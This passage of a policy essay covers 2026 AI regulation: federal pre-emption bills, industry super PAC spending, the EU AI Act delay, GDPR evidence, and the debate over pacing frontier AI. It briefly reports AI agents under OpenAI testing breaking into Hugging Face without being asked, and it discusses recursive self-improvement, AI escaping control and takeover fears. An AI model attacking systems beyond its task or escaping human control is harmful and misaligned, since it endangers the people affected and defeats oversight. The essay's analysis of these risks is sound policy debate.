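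Supporters of pre-emption then began to offer federal rules in exchange. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July some of its sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Within about a year, the Republican sponsors of pre-emption had gone from proposing no rules to proposing audits that SB 53 doesn't require.

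### The industry's money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who would write AI laws. They and their executives gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

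The money went to groups on opposing sides of AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national standard. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has substantial backing from Anthropic.

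The biggest fight between Public First and the industry-backed Leading the Future was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported AI rules and had campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

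Leading the Future spent more cautiously after that, mostly on safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links the industry's change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. In South Carolina, two pro-industry groups spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

The election results were more mixed than Hashim (2026) suggests in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, which concludes that the industry's groups did poorly and the safety groups "won big". Sataua lists a Florida race in which the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. Most Republicans backed by either side lost, because Democrats won almost everywhere. Hashim himself doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local contests, so the results are weak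 evidence of how voters view acceleration.

Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, they will need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026), a Democratic congresswoman who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, urges her party not to wait for the 2028 presidential election. But Trump can veto any bill, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*.

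### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union's AI Act is much broader than the American laws. It became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Bans on a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, began in February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models followed that August. The largest part covers "high-risk" uses, including software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Makers of these systems will have to manage risks, document their data and make sure a person can oversee the system.

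The EU has postponed its high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. The bodies writing the technical standards had fallen behind, so companies would have had to comply before the standards were finished. Critics of SB 1047 had worried about the same problem. The high-risk rules can't yet have blocked any sales, although some companies may have dropped projects in anticipation.

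### Whether progress slowed

Frontier AI has improved faster since these laws began to appear. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours and that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

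The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174, ahead of the trend.

This doesn't prove the laws were harmless. For most of the period there was hardly any law to cause a slowdown, since SB 53 had been in force for only ten months when METR reported. Investment in chips and data centres also grew enormously in those years and could have hidden a modest effect. If the doubling time would have been 3.4 months without the laws, instead of 3.6, time horizons would have grown 11.5-fold in a year instead of 10-fold. The laws would then have delayed progress by about three weeks, which neither measure is precise enough to detect.

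Both measures also track the best models, which come from a few rich companies, so they would miss a start-up that never launched or a model whose weights its maker decided not to publish. The figures make it unlikely that SB 53 has slowed the leading companies much, which is expected because the law mainly requires them to publish documents. The figures don't show what SB 1047 would have done, because it never took effect.

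Opposition to data centres may slow AI more than any safety law has. Stan reports that voters backed restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. Hashim quotes Goldman Sachs's warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American capacity. Most of these voters worried about electricity bills, water and noise, so even a sharp slowdown in building would not show that fear of dangerous AI had held the technology back.

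### What compliance costs, and what Europe got late

The best-known cost estimates are for Europe's rules on high-risk AI. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking it, or 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value in total. A company without a suitable quality-management system would also have to set one up, which a study for the Commission priced at €193,000 to €330,000. That would add at most €6,600 per product for a company with fifty products, but up to nearly twice the product's value for a company with only one.

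The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, used the same study to calculate that the AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The study's researchers objected that the calculation assumed no company already followed any of the required practices. Because of the postponement, nobody can yet compare either side's forecast with actual costs.

Europeans have had to wait for some AI products. When Apple and Meta announced that they would withhold AI from the EU, a16z cited this as evidence that developers might abandon California too. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones. Meta's assistant arrived in March 2025, about 18 months late. These delays are a real drawback of regulation, but the companies blamed competition and data protection law, and the AI Act's duties had not begun when they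 made their announcements. Most Europeans could use ChatGPT in the meantime, so the delays probably did them little harm.

### What happened to apps under Europe's privacy law

The closest thing to a natural experiment is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In a 2022 study of 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019, the economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found that the law led about a third of the apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

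The loss matters even though many of the apps that left had few users, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, and half as many attempts produce fewer hits. Using a market model that accounts for this, the economists estimated that GDPR would reduce both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third in the long run. This is good evidence for the e/acc founders' argument that rules do harm by reducing the variety of things people try.

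App stores are global, so the economists relied mainly on comparing the market before and after the law, and their estimate may include the effects of other changes in 2018. They also didn't put a value on the privacy people gained. Some of the missing apps may have made their money by collecting data that users would not knowingly have given away.

The GDPR app study is a poor guide to laws like SB 53. GDPR applied to a student with a flashlight app as well as to Google, and it did its damage by discouraging huge numbers of small developers. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one is unlikely to abandon it just because it has to publish a safety framework. Europe's rules for high-risk AI are much more like GDPR. They make some allowances for small companies but don't exempt them, so the app study is a good reason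 to expect fewer European start-ups in fields such as hiring software.

### Whether safety rules protect the biggest companies

Accelerationists often say that large AI companies welcome regulation because it keeps out competitors. The effects of GDPR, the EU's privacy law, give this claim some support. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers shortly after the law took effect, and that Google gained market share from its smaller rivals.

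Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that none of the large companies publicly supported SB 1047 and that many opposed it, either directly or through trade groups. Anthropic later wrote that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the large companies wanted the bill to protect them from rivals, though it isn't conclusive, because a company can oppose a rule that would hurt its rivals more.

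Size thresholds weaken the charge further. An early version of SB 53 had no revenue test. Lawmakers added a $100 million threshold to spare start-ups, according to another California State Assembly analysis, and the final law raised it to $500 million. Suppose compliance takes 20 people who each cost $500,000 a year, or $10 million in total. That would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company just above the threshold and 0.02 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. It would be 20 per cent for a company with revenue of $50 million, but a company that size is exempt from the main duties. The burden is therefore heaviest on the smallest companies the law fully covers, but start-ups avoid most of it.

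Thresholds protect start-ups less well from a law's indirect effects. If a strict law led Meta to stop publishing its models, small companies that build on them would have to pay a large company for access to its models, even though the law did not apply to them. SB 53 puts little pressure on companies to stop publishing models because it doesn't forbid any release. A federal law that required government approval of the most powerful models could create much more pressure, especially if the approval process handled open models badly.

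## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI and the accelerationist replies

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, but in 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies began asking for limits on how fast they could improve their models. Most of them want pacing, which means slowing frontier AI progress without stopping it. Accelerationists could no longer reply that only outsiders wanted a slowdown, so many questioned the companies' motives instead.

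### From the employees' letter to a legislative plan

The companies' main worry is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. In what researchers call recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor without human help, and the successor would do the same. Progress might then become too fast for people to check. No model can do this yet, but Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026) reported that Anthropic already wanted AI laboratories to prepare for a coordinated slowdown.

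In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that hundreds of agents had taken part, although nobody had asked them to attack it.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies, appeared on 28 July. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It had 1,324 signatures by early August (Willison, 2026). The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. These tools would be used only if a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety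 slowdown*, 2026).

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that companies should slow down now because AI has sped up sharply since the summer and because a more capable group of agents could have turned the July incident into a catastrophe. He thinks the pause campaigners demanded in 2023 made little sense, since the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He believes researchers can learn this from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction.

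On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. After finishing a much stronger model, a company would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

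Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the two men want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

### How much a waiting period would slow AI

During the waiting period, a company could still sell its new model or use it to look for medicines, but it would have to keep building the next one with older models. Suppose the new model would make research 20 per cent faster. Work that takes 90 days without it would take 75 days with it, so the rule would delay research by 15 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the delay would be 45 days. The delay recurs with each new model and is longest when AI is speeding up research the most. Anyone who thinks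 self-improvement is mostly hype should therefore expect the rule to cause very little delay.

Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates the rule's total effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, he expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. Extending their result to a 90-day wait gives a delay of about six months. The two estimates don't confirm each other because they come from the same model, and Lifland says his are very uncertain.

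Six months is much less than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which Gould and Bostock expect would delay superintelligence by 37 days if every developer followed it. The company has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, but in Lifland's model this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

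### Whether pacing protects the largest companies

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He wrote that audits and similar requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

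Sacks is right about fixed costs, but a federal law could exempt most start-ups through revenue thresholds, as the state laws do. A business that adapts a small model for its own use isn't building a frontier model, so the waiting period wouldn't apply to it. Sacks has more reason to worry that later amendments could extend the law to small models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also fear these models, especially those that people can download and modify.

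The waiting period would be an odd way for a market leader to hold back its rivals. Anthropic's version covers only models that advance the frontier. If a law used the same wording, a company three months behind could use its new model immediately while the leader waited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei also opposes two things that large companies often want from a federal law, broad pre-emption of state laws and protection from lawsuits for companies that comply with federal rules.

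Some supporters of regulation share the concern about capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This seems a better response than Sacks's, because if companies would write rules that favour themselves, Congress should write the rules without them.

### Whether the companies mean it

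Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the alarm was "becoming a panic". Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested someone had orchestrated the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure set off the September debate. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the commercial argument from the other side of politics, that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

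A company in the lead may well gain if everyone slows down, and frightening warnings can attract investors. But delays hurt a company that has just gone public. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price in late November, and the company has recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The employees' letter is also hard to explain as a plan to help Anthropic, since many signatories work for its rivals.

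Sacks's best question is why companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Part of the answer is that competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination will need government support. The rest is that a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to companies that don't, while the danger from those companies remains.

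That doesn't fully explain why Anthropic chose 14 days when its chief executive recommends at least 60. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. Competition may leave Anthropic little choice, or the company may care more about its lead than Amodei admits. A law would help in either case because it would bind Anthropic along with everyone else.

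### The race with China

The China argument is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, an authoritarian government could end up with the most powerful AI. Amodei accepts much of this and gives it as one of his reasons for rejecting a full pause. He also supports three bills to tighten controls on chips, and he thinks these controls and America's existing lead leave room for reasonable precautions.

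The lead may be too short for that. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public models from any company. Epoch AI put the gap between downloadable and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity. A 90-day waiting period that delayed superintelligence by six months could use up most or all of either gap.

However, the lead would probably shrink by less than the full delay. Chinese developers learn from American models, partly by training their own models on the answers, so they would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. They also have fewer advanced chips. A lead is also worth little if the leader can't control what it builds, since an American system that escaped control would be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. The argument is therefore a strong objection to the United States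 slowing down alone for years, but a weaker one to a delay of a few months that the government could shorten if China began to catch up.

It is also a reason to negotiate. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline falls far short of an agreement to slow down, which would require each country to check how the other was using its data centres.

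### What a 90-day wait would cost

Accelerationists also say that slowing AI delays cures. Amodei takes this argument seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

On the accelerationists' most favourable assumptions, superintelligence would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived. If a 90-day waiting period delayed it by six months, about 31 million people would die during the delay, based on Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day.

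That is about 0.4 per cent of the eight billion people alive. For a disaster that would kill everyone, a wait meant to prevent it would prevent more deaths than it causes if it lowered the chance of the disaster by more than 0.4 percentage points. If the starting risk is 20 per cent, the wait would have to remove only about 2 per cent of that risk. It would have to remove about 8 per cent of a starting risk of 5 per cent, and nearly 40 per cent of a starting risk of 1 per cent. If the starting risk is below 0.4 per cent, the wait can't prevent more deaths than it causes. On his own assumptions, Verdon is therefore right to reject the wait, because he puts the risk at zero or nearly zero.

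The waiting period would probably lead to far fewer than 31 million deaths. Doctors and biologists could still use a new model on its first day, and new drugs would still have to go through trials. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't worried about extinction expect AI to match human thinkers soon but to transform the physical world slowly. If they are right, trials, factories and hospitals would hold up many cures anyway, and a six-month delay to the AI itself would matter less.

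Waiting helps only if companies use the time well. Amodei says that postponing the next model helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This shows there was work to do, but we can't tell from the total how many of the issues were serious. Waiting could also increase the danger if a less careful developer used those months to take the lead.

### Concentrated power and defensive technology

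Amodei's plan would let the government stop a company from training a model, which is the kind of central control Verdon fears. A president could abuse that authority to punish a critic or help a friend. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements, because the science of measuring risk is immature.

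Doing nothing could also concentrate power. If one company automated its research first, it might pull so far ahead that no rival could catch up. Some restrictions would make this worse. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be released safely. A law that blocked releases but allowed unlimited internal use would leave only a few companies with access to the best AI. The waiting period avoids this problem because it restricts what companies do internally.

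Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a different answer in 2023 called d/acc, with the "d" standing mainly for defence and decentralisation. He wants people to speed up technologies that make attacks harder, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and to spread them widely so that nobody needs a central authority for protection. D/acc shares e/acc's enthusiasm for building but rejects its assumption that progress will go in a good direction without being steered.

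Many tools help attackers as well as defenders, which makes d/acc difficult. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, and cryptographers have formed a group to respond. Defenders benefited because they heard about it first, but the same ability would have done harm if an attacker had got there first. So d/acc works best when defenders get a new capability some time before everyone else.

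Buterin reached a similar conclusion about time. In January 2025 he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need new permission each week from three international bodies, which could authorise only all of the chips or none. This partly answers Verdon, because nobody could use the system to switch off only their rivals, but the three bodies would still have enormous power.

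### Slowing down in order to go faster

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) argues that people who want rapid progress should support pacing. He adapts a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI."

An accident can delay a technology more than a precaution would have, as happened with driverless cars after Cruise's crash. Suppose an AI disaster would lead governments to ban frontier development for five years, and a 90-day waiting period would delay development by six months. The waiting period would then speed up progress on average if it lowered the chance of such a disaster by more than ten percentage points, even ignoring the harm to victims.

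That is a large reduction to expect from one rule, and so far there has been no sign of a ban. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Congress passed no new AI law and companies kept building more powerful models. A disaster with many deaths might well provoke a much stronger reaction, but the argument based on speed alone is weaker than the one based on lives.

### The case for a full pause

The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's plan is much too weak. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He and his colleagues want companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, while the government tries hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, they would want the companies to resume research as slowly as possible without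 losing.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

These fears depend partly on a recent METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who cite the estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can fully replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. In August, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the forecast could easily move back to a later date.

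Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He may be right that it is infeasible, since nobody has shown that China would join. But his objection that it would give up AI's benefits is weaker, because people could keep using existing models while work on stronger ones was paused. The choice between his plan and a pause depends mainly on how long safety research will take. A longer waiting period could provide much of the time needed if the research takes a year or two, but a 90-day wait would barely help if it takes ten.

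### What companies and governments have agreed

By early December 2026 no government had limited how fast companies may improve AI. The main American agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that leading companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. These measures don't limit the speed of development, but they could make it easier to check whether companies comply with a future limit.

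In September a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify, but they haven't announced one. Anthropic has let METR's evaluators into the company and adopted a 14-day wait, which it describes as an experiment. The company says it will postpone its next model beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

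Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan has met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That overstates the wider industry's opposition, given what OpenAI proposed on the same day. Hassabis has also endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control, though no government has yet turned that call into a treaty.
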